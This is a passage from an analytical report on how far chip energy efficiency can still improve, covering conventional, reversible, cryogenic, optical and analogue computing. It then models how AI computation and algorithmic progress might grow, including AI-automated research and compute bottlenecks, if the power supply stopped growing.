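Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Frank was then at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. Frank and Edwards start from the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which predicts how small and efficient transistors will become. In the roadmap, the energy of a logic signal improves only about 2× by 2037 and levels off around 0.2 femtojoules. They estimate that designers could get perhaps another 4× before thermal noise became a problem, for a total of 8×, which they round to 10×. Elsewhere in the same slides, they give a range of 2× to 12×, depending on how far the voltage can fall.

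At 1.4× a year, a tenfold improvement would take 7 years. The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Limit | Headroom | Years at 1.4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of the industry roadmap | 2× | 2 |
| Frank and Edwards, thermal noise | about 10× | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation below | 80× | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 420× | 18 |
| Ho and colleagues, one standard deviation above | 2,100× | 23 |
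| Landauer's bound, 10 erasures per 8-bit operation | 9 million× | 48 |

The years are for comparing distances. They aren't a forecast, because progress would probably slow as chips approached a limit. Frank and Edwards write in a later article, *Industry perspective* (2025), that the roadmaps show a gain of about 2× over the next dozen years, or only 1.06× a year.

### What separates the two estimates

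Ho and colleagues took the pessimistic end of their ranges for wires and voltage from the same roadmap. We can therefore compare the energy needed to charge one wire in a current chip, a chip at the end of the roadmap, and a chip in the middle of their ranges.

| | Current chips | Roadmap for 2037 | Ho and colleagues, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
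| Wire length per switch | 240 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |
| Energy per wire | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Improvement | | 1.7× | 127× |

The two analyses agree up to the end of the roadmap, since 1.7× is close to the 2× that Frank and Edwards report. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.245 volts gives another 6×. Frank and Edwards also get 6× from running conventional logic at 0.245 volts, and multiplying this by their 2× gives their upper figure of 12×.

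The rest of the 127× comes from wires a quarter as long as on the roadmap, with a third of the capacitance per metre. Frank and Edwards don't expect such improvements in wires. In their figures, wires and other overheads make a logic signal use 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistor channels alone. In the middle case of Ho and colleagues, wires only double the energy of the transistors.

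The last difference is that Frank and Edwards measure only the energy of one logic signal, while Ho and colleagues also allow for chip architectures that use fewer signals per operation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch and the square rule holds, the H100 uses the equivalent of about 900 switches per 4-bit operation. Cutting this to 300 would reduce the energy per operation by another factor of 3.

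Multiplying the steps gives 1.7 × 6 × 12 × 3, or roughly 370×, which is close to the central estimate of 420×. The match is partly luck, since this calculation is about wires and starts from the H100, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most.

The 12× gain from better wires is the most doubtful. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per metre stayed about the same in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which delays signals, and the insulating materials that would reduce capacitance are often too brittle for manufacturing. Without the gain from wires, the remaining possible improvement is about 30×, which would take ten years at 1.4× a year.

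The 6× gain from lower voltage is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage acceptably low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. At 0.5 volts, the gain over the roadmap is only 1.4×, and the total gain without better wires falls to about 8×. Lower voltages would also slow the chip.

Reliability contributes less to the disagreement than one might expect. In Ho and colleagues' middle case, switching a transistor takes about 42 kT, and raising this to 100 kT would lower the efficiency limit by a factor of only 1.7.

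Predictions of this kind do not have a good record. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2004) put a likely practical limit for transistors at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, a tenth of what chips then used, and expected chips to reach it in four to eight years. They took 18 years, since the 2023 slides by Frank and Edwards give about the same energy for the smallest gates of 2022. The expected practical limit is again about a tenth of what chips use.

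The roadmaps have also been too optimistic at times. According to MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview with one of the researchers behind the synapse example, the 2005 edition projected clock speeds of 28.4 gigahertz for 2014, but actual processors reached 4 gigahertz.

Supercomputers have gained about as much efficiency from other changes as from smaller transistors. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the fastest machine of 1997, with Frontier, which led in 2022. Efficiency rose about 41,600-fold. Smaller transistors account for a factor of 200, and architecture and everything else for a factor of 208. AI chips already have much of this second gain, through matrix units and short number formats. Expecting another factor of 200 would be optimistic, but a limit on transistors alone would probably leave some room for better designs to raise efficiency.

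### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer loses information. When a chip adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, nobody can tell from the 8 whether the inputs were 3 and 5 or 1 and 7. If the chip also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 by subtraction, so it loses no information and there is no minimum amount of heat. This is called reversible computing.

A long calculation would soon fill the memory with intermediate results. Works in Progress describes the solution that the physicist Charles Bennett published in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, keeping every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This takes about twice as many steps and requires extra memory while it runs.

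Reversible logic would save little by itself, because current chips lose far more energy to abrupt switching than to erasure. When a chip connects a wire straight to a fixed voltage, charging the wire wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually instead. If charging takes a time t through a resistance R, the current is CV ÷ t, and the energy lost is

(current)² × R × t = (RC ÷ t) × CV²

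If t is 10 times RC, the circuit loses 0.1 CV², a fifth of the usual loss. If t is 100 times RC, the loss falls to a fiftieth of the usual amount. Leakage sets a lower limit on the loss, since a slower circuit leaks for longer on each operation.

The two ideas depend on each other. To take charge off a wire gently, the supply has to start at the wire's voltage, so the circuit needs a record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. *RENESIS* (2026) explains that the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit un-computes the value. The supply must also store the returned energy, usually in a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth.

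### What reversible chips cost, and what they have achieved

An adiabatic chip that runs at half the speed uses half the energy per operation and does half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, gives this fourfold reduction in an article by FirstPrinciples. Two such chips would together do as many operations per second as the original, on half the power.

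Running chips slower to save energy requires many more of them. To do ten times as much total computation with the same power, a site has to use a tenth of the energy per operation. Each chip then runs at a tenth of the speed, so the site needs 100 times as many chips. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. At those prices, replacing one chip with two at half speed would cost an extra $30,000 and save about $1,500 of electricity. The replacement would make sense only if power were very scarce or chips became much cheaper.

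Reversible circuits are also larger, because they need extra wires for values they would otherwise discard and extra steps to un-compute them. *RENESIS* is a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares this overhead with the energy recovered. The technique suits chips that constantly repeat the same calculations, as AI chips generally do.

Frank and Edwards calculate that adiabatic switching could eventually be about 100× as energy-efficient as the best conventional CMOS, or 400× at equal voltage. These figures do not yet subtract the overhead of reversible designs, and the large gains appear only when chips give off very little heat per unit area. In one case the gain was 21× at 0.18 watts per square centimetre. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, so the same power would have to be spread over almost 500 times as much silicon. Chips this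 cool can be stacked densely, which saves space but not manufacturing cost.

Measured savings so far are much smaller. Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip used around 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works for Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonator.

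According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes a report in the trade publication EE Times, an ordinary circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple bank of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. The 1.41 figure matches the 30% saving. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and was made with a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old.

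A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of ordinary progress in AI chips. Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator, so later chips may do much better. But nobody has yet shown a reversible chip that multiplies matrices more efficiently than a good conventional one. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* (April 2026) still described Vaire's chips as proof of concept.

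Vaire also has an interest in the debate about limits, because Frank's estimate that conventional chips have little room left to improve supports the case for its product. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, and Frank held similar views long before joining the company. But the lower estimates of room for improvement in this section come mostly from one research group.

### Cold, light and analogue signals

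Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's bound, which is proportional to temperature, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving. At 4 kelvin, the minimum heat from erasing a bit is 1/75 of that at 300 kelvin. A refrigerator then has to pump that heat up to room temperature, and even an ideal one needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work for each joule of heat. Adding this work multiplies the energy by 75, which brings the total back to the minimum at 300 kelvin.

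Cold still has practical benefits, because transistors leak less and some metals become superconducting, which removes their resistance. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per switching element, where T is the temperature of the cold circuit. With an ideal refrigerator, the total including cooling would be 24 kT with T at room temperature, below the 42 kT per transistor in the middle case of Ho and colleagues. Real refrigerators use several times as much power as an ideal one, which would cancel that advantage.

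*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a cryogenic reversible circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. If it ran at 4 kelvin, even an ideal refrigerator would use more energy than this 30-fold reduction saved. The design would save electricity only if its signals also carried much less energy than those in ordinary chips.

Optical chips calculate with light, which can travel across a chip without charging wires. But their inputs and the model's parameters usually come from electronic memory, so the chip has to convert numbers into light and convert the results back. If each conversion took 1 picojoule, the chip would have to use each converted number in more than 11 operations to beat the B300's 89 femtojoules per operation, even if the optical arithmetic used no energy. *AI-on-Chip Systems* reports that a typical optical component is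 about 10 micrometres across, thousands of times the size of a transistor gate, which limits how many fit on a chip.

Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages and currents. The current through a resistor is the voltage divided by the resistance, so a resistor can perform a multiplication, and joining several wires adds their currents. This avoids switching hundreds of transistors for each operation. But each extra bit of precision requires halving the noise relative to the signal, which takes about four times the signal energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 would therefore take about 256 times as much. Converting the results back into digital form can also use up much of the energy saved.

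*Predictive first-principles simulations* gives a range of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for such alternatives. The B300 is already within that range at 4 bits, though this is based on its peak rating.

People who favour brain-like chips often cite the brain as proof that far better efficiency is possible. Frank and Edwards estimate that the brain uses 20 watts for about 700 trillion synapse firings a second, or 29 femtojoules per firing. If one firing does as much as one 4-bit operation, the brain is only about three times as efficient as the B300. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's advantage over current AI hardware at between 30× and 3,000×. The estimate depends mostly on how many operations one firing is worth, which neuroscientists have not settled.

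## What a flat power supply would permit: growth calculations and the feedback argument

If the electricity supply for AI stopped growing, better chips alone could multiply AI computation by a factor of 14 to 80 in ten years. Computation in leading systems has recently grown at a pace that would multiply it by about 9,500 over the same period. How much this gap would slow AI progress depends on whether algorithms keep improving, and above all on whether AI systems can improve them without a growing supply of chips for experiments.

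### Growth on constant power

The calculations below rest on these assumptions:

- AI facilities draw the same total power every year.
- Facility overhead and utilisation stay the same.
- Every site always has the newest chips.
- Chip efficiency improves by 1.3×, 1.4× or 1.55× a year. The middle rate is the long-run trend for AI chips, and the highest includes the one-off gain from adding matrix units.

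| Growth per year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, low (1.3×) | 2.2× | 3.7× | 14× |
| Chips, middle (1.4×) | 2.7× | 5.4× | 29× |
| Chips, high (1.55×) | 3.7× | 8.9× | 80× |
| Recent growth of leading systems (2.5×) | 16× | 98× | 9,500× |

The next table adds improvement in algorithms. The lower figure in each cell assumes a rate of 1.57× a year, as in the experiment that held computation fixed. The higher figure assumes 2.7× a year, which comes from a period when computation was growing.

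| Growth per year before algorithms | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, low (1.3×) | 8.5–43× | 35–530× | 1,300–280,000× |
| Chips, middle (1.4×) | 11–54× | 51–770× | 2,600–600,000× |
| Chips, high (1.55×) | 14–73× | 85–1,300× | 7,300–1.6 million× |
| Recent growth of leading systems (2.5×) | 60–310× | 930–14,000× | 870,000–200 million× |

At the middle rate, chips would take 2.7 years to deliver the growth in raw computation that leading systems have recently achieved in one year. Growth in effective compute would slow less, because better algorithms add to it with or without a power limit. If algorithms improve by 2.7× a year in both cases, a year's growth in effective compute would instead take 1.4 years.

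These growth rates can be converted into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index using the slope from Cunningham and colleagues. Growth of 2.5 × 2.7 = 6.8× a year adds about 12 points a year. With constant power, growth of 1.4 × 2.7 = 3.8× adds about 9. If the power limit also cut algorithmic progress from 2.7× to 1.57×, the gain would be about 5 points. With constant power, progress would therefore run at between 40% and 70% of its former speed, provided the slope held.

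The ten-year figures are the least reliable. If conventional chips can become only about ten times more efficient, as Frank and Edwards estimate, none of the three rates of chip improvement could continue for the full ten years.

The comparison with 2.5× is also inexact, because that rate describes the largest single systems and the limit applies to all AI power. Extending the trend to June 2030, Pilz and colleagues project a leading system with 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, 2 million chips and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. If the leading system stayed at Colossus's 300 megawatts and improved only in efficiency, at their rate of 1.34× a year, it would reach about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s by then, about a twentieth as much.

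The largest AI system could still grow under a limit on total power. The biggest AI data centre in November 2026 needed about 1.2 gigawatts, while the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts. A company could build a system five times as large by taking power from other sites. This would add as much computation as almost five years of chip progress at 1.4× a year, but it could happen only once.

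### Waiting for old chips to retire

More efficient chips save power only once they replace old ones. Suppose chips last five years, each year's purchases draw an equal share of the total power, and efficiency improves 1.4× a year. Relative to the newest chips, the five vintages have efficiencies of 1, 0.71, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.26, for a fleet average of 0.57.

A growing fleet has newer chips on average than one that has stopped growing. If total power doubles every year, the newest chips draw about half of it, and the fleet's average computation per watt is 80% of theirs. When growth stops, the fleet gradually ages and the average falls to 57%, which cancels almost exactly one year of chip progress.

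The next table shows the transition if each year owners replace chips that draw a fifth of the fleet's power, starting with the oldest. Before the limit, total computation was multiplying by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 each year.

| Year after power stops growing | Growth that year | Total growth | Total growth if every chip were always new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24× | 1.24× | 1.40× |
| 2 | 1.26× | 1.56× | 1.96× |
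| 3 | 1.30× | 2.03× | 2.74× |
| 4 | 1.35× | 2.74× | 3.84× |
| 5 | 1.40× | 3.84× | 5.38× |

From the fifth year, the fleet grows at the full 1.4× a year but stays one year behind. Over ten years it grows about 21×, compared with 29× in the first table.

Growth could be much slower during the transition. If owners kept every chip for exactly five years, retirements would free only 3% of the fleet's power in the first year, because so few chips would be that old, and total computation would grow by about 5%.

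Growth in computation could also be smoother if chip factories kept up their output. If each year's new chips drew as much power in total as those delivered in the last year of growth, owners could replace about half the fleet every year, and computation would grow 1.5× in the first year and 1.4× in each year after that. They would have to scrap chips after two years, which makes little sense while power is plentiful but might under a limit, because an old chip takes up power that a better one could use.

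A chip shortage would have the opposite effect. If owners could replace only a tenth of the fleet each year, the fleet's average efficiency would eventually settle at 34% of the newest chip's. The long-run growth rate would still be 1.4×, but from a much lower level.

These delays affect total capacity more than frontier training, since a developer can put its newest chips into its largest system. But the limit might also slow chip progress, because chipmakers with shrinking sales would have less money for research. In the example with a fifth of chips replaced each year, the chips bought in the first year draw only 39% as much power in total as those bought the year before.

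### How software could accelerate on the same chips

All these calculations assume that algorithms improve at a steady rate. Progress could accelerate if AI systems did the research, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have developed the main version of this argument.

The outcome depends on r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r is above 1, the supply of AI researchers grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

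The table applies the growth model Ord uses, assuming that AI does all the research, computation is constant and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Times are multiples of the first doubling time.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3.3 |

If the first doubling takes 8.4 months, the pace Ho and colleagues found for language models, a 1,000-fold gain takes 17 years at r = 0.8, seven years at r = 1, a little over four at r = 1.2 and just over two at r = 2. An r above 1 therefore does not by itself mean an explosion within months.

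Tadepalli collects published estimates of r, and most of them fall close to the threshold:

| Estimate | Central value | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | | 1–4 | several kinds of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | computer vision |
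| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | mostly language models |

Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion on fixed computation, which is that AI must take over more research tasks as well as need less computation for each one. Research tasks depend on each other, so any that AI can't do would limit overall progress even if AI needed less computation for the rest. Automating more tasks without reducing the computation each one needs would spread the same chips across more work.

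Tadepalli estimates how fast AI takes over tasks by combining the growth in the length of task that AI can complete with the distribution of task lengths in research. The second condition looks easier to meet, since its central value is 3.45 and 1 would be enough. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. This figure reflects how little the data settle, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments.

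The distance to physical limits determines how long an acceleration could last. Forethought derives its estimate of about twelve factors of ten for software as follows:

- A human learns from birth to adulthood with about 10²⁴ operations.
- A future model, which Forethought calls GPT-6, might take 10²⁹. Matching the human would save five factors of ten.
- Better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's might save another four to ten.
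- The total is nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

The midpoint depends heavily on the 10²⁹ figure. If recent leading models, at around 10²⁶, already count as roughly human-level, the gap to the human is only two factors of ten and the midpoint falls to nine, which would still leave room for a billionfold gain.

Forethought describes two more feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI-run factories build more of them. Forethought measures how far chip production could grow by the energy that civilisation could capture, so a flat power supply rules out the production loop by definition. The software and chip design loops would remain, and together they have room for about eighteen tenfold improvements.

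### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection is that testing ideas takes computation. If the chips are fixed, a million AI researchers might mostly wait in a queue.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula for effective research effort F:

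F = (γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computation available for research, L is research labour by humans or AI, and γ is the weight on computation. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, K stays at 1, γ is one half and L increases.

| σ | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
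| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements and research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are, whereas above 1 they are substitutes and effort keeps growing as researchers are added. Whitfill and Wu show that with σ below 1, algorithms can improve explosively on fixed computation only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed human staff could also have set off the explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

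They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and σ is above 1 if companies increased computation per employee by a larger proportion than relative prices changed. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that if wages doubled relative to the price of computation, a company would use about six times as much computation per researcher.

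The second version counts experiments instead of operations. A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, and those runs were growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as operations became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

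The two versions use the same weak data but give opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which final training runs took 10% of research and development computation and experiments took 90%. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant. But assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

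An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with the companies' rapid hiring throughout the period. If the number of experiments had been constant, new staff would have added nothing.

The objection can be answered in several ways even if σ is below 1. The ceiling may be high, since research effort can still rise 16-fold at σ = 0.8 in the table. AI researchers might also choose experiments better or learn more from small ones. In the second model, a team that can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the frontier size can run a thousand experiments with the computation of one frontier-size run. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if AI improved it, the effective number of experiments would grow without more chips. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI concludes from its own and others' empirical work that bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough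 to prevent rapid gains once AI research is automated.

### A middle case

A common compromise sets σ at 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

With fixed computation, ten times as much labour speeds up progress by a factor of 3.5. This speed-up has no ceiling, but the threshold for acceleration rises because the feedback now runs only through labour, so r has to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8. Among the central estimates above, only Ho and Whitfill's figure for language models, 1.89, exceeds this threshold, although Eth and Davidson's range also extends well beyond it.

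Some of those estimates are also too high for this purpose. Tadepalli got 1.07 by comparing efficiency growth with staff growth, but research computation was growing too. If it grew as fast as the world's stock of AI computing, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate at 3.3× a year, then by the same formula total research effort grew about 2.7× a year. The estimate of r then falls to 0.91, half of what an acceleration would require.

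How much labour matters is disputed. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that making researchers five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40× if staff were already four times as productive. In a formula like Greenblatt's, Redwood's guess implies an exponent on labour of 0.43, and Anthropic's estimate implies 0.19. With an exponent of 0.19, progress would accelerate on fixed computation only if r were above 5, which is higher than any estimate in the table.

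*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI, provides another guess about the effect of scarce computation. It estimates that limiting research that makes models more capable to 15% of a company's computation from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In its illustrative example, a company spends 64% of its computation on such research. The cap would remove more than three quarters of that, the equivalent of about four years of chip progress. Larsen and Dean evidently expect AI labour to make up for much of the loss.

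### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude, the company's model, led 26% of the work in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

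The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, reports that the share was below 1% in February, and that by August Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July and sorted them into 378 categories. One set of Claude models investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

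A company's rating of its own work, made with its own model, is not strong evidence, though the rise since February is too steep to dismiss easily. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the speed directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, mostly by assisting human researchers.

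Tadepalli disputes the 80% in the post that contains Greenblatt's formula. If AI made researchers more productive, Tadepalli argues, Anthropic had good reason to buy more research computation for them, and that computation caused some of the speedup. Accounting for it reduces AI's share of the speedup to less than half. If effective labour and computation both doubled, the formula gives twice the progress, but with computation fixed it gives only 2^0.55 = 1.46×. On this view, a power limit would have prevented a large part of the acceleration that METR found.

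OpenAI's figures also show AI labour and computation growing together. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. Experiments per active researcher reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computation had also grown a lot. It expects computation to become a more important constraint as others ease. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

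An unplanned test at OpenAI suggests that researchers there had more ideas than they had chips to test them on. In August, new security rules restricted work on a model called Astra. The following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the free chips, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

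AI researchers also use computation. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. With a fixed power supply, the computation for that growth would have to come from experiments, training or serving customers.

Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether the loop already sustains itself. In their model, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, which is about 15% per full point. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, while the index rose 16 points over the relevant period. This works out to 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), which is some way below the 15% threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate.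 However, later points on the index have probably raised productivity more than earlier ones, which a two-year average would not show.

The same model shows how an acceleration could begin and then stall. Suppose two parts of a training system each use half of its computing resources, and AI can improve only one of them. The total can fall by at most half, however quickly AI improves that part. AI is likely to make the fastest progress on parts where a computer can check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and some of those parts have little room left for improvement.

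### Months for software, years for chips

Developers can install better software on all their chips as soon as it is ready, but a more efficient chip has to be designed, manufactured and installed. Nvidia has released its main designs about two years apart since 2020, and owners then need years to replace their old chips.

Suppose AI finds an algorithm that doubles efficiency and, on the same day, designs a chip that does the same. The algorithm would double the whole fleet's output within weeks. Even if deliveries of the chip started immediately, replacing a fifth of the fleet each year would raise output by 20% in the first year and take five years to double it.

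A software acceleration could therefore end before AI-designed chips made much difference. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* suggests that a software loop could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. At 2.7× a year, that would be a gain of 20× to 140×. Ordinary progress in chips would provide at most 1.4× in the same year.

Slow improvement in chips would matter more if a shortage of experiments prevented a software explosion. Suppose AI does all the research, progress follows Greenblatt's formula, and r is 0.91. On chips that never improve, algorithmic progress gradually dies away. If chips improve 1.4× a year on constant power, they run more AI researchers and more experiments every year, and algorithmic growth settles at a steady rate g, measured in natural logarithms:

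g = 0.91 × ln 1.4 ÷ (1 − 0.55 × 0.91) = 0.61

That is about 1.8× a year. With a fixed human staff and no AI researchers, the same assumptions give only 1.15×. When the chips are included, effective compute would grow about 2.6× a year with AI researchers and 1.6× without them. Recent trends in leading systems and algorithms imply 6.8×.
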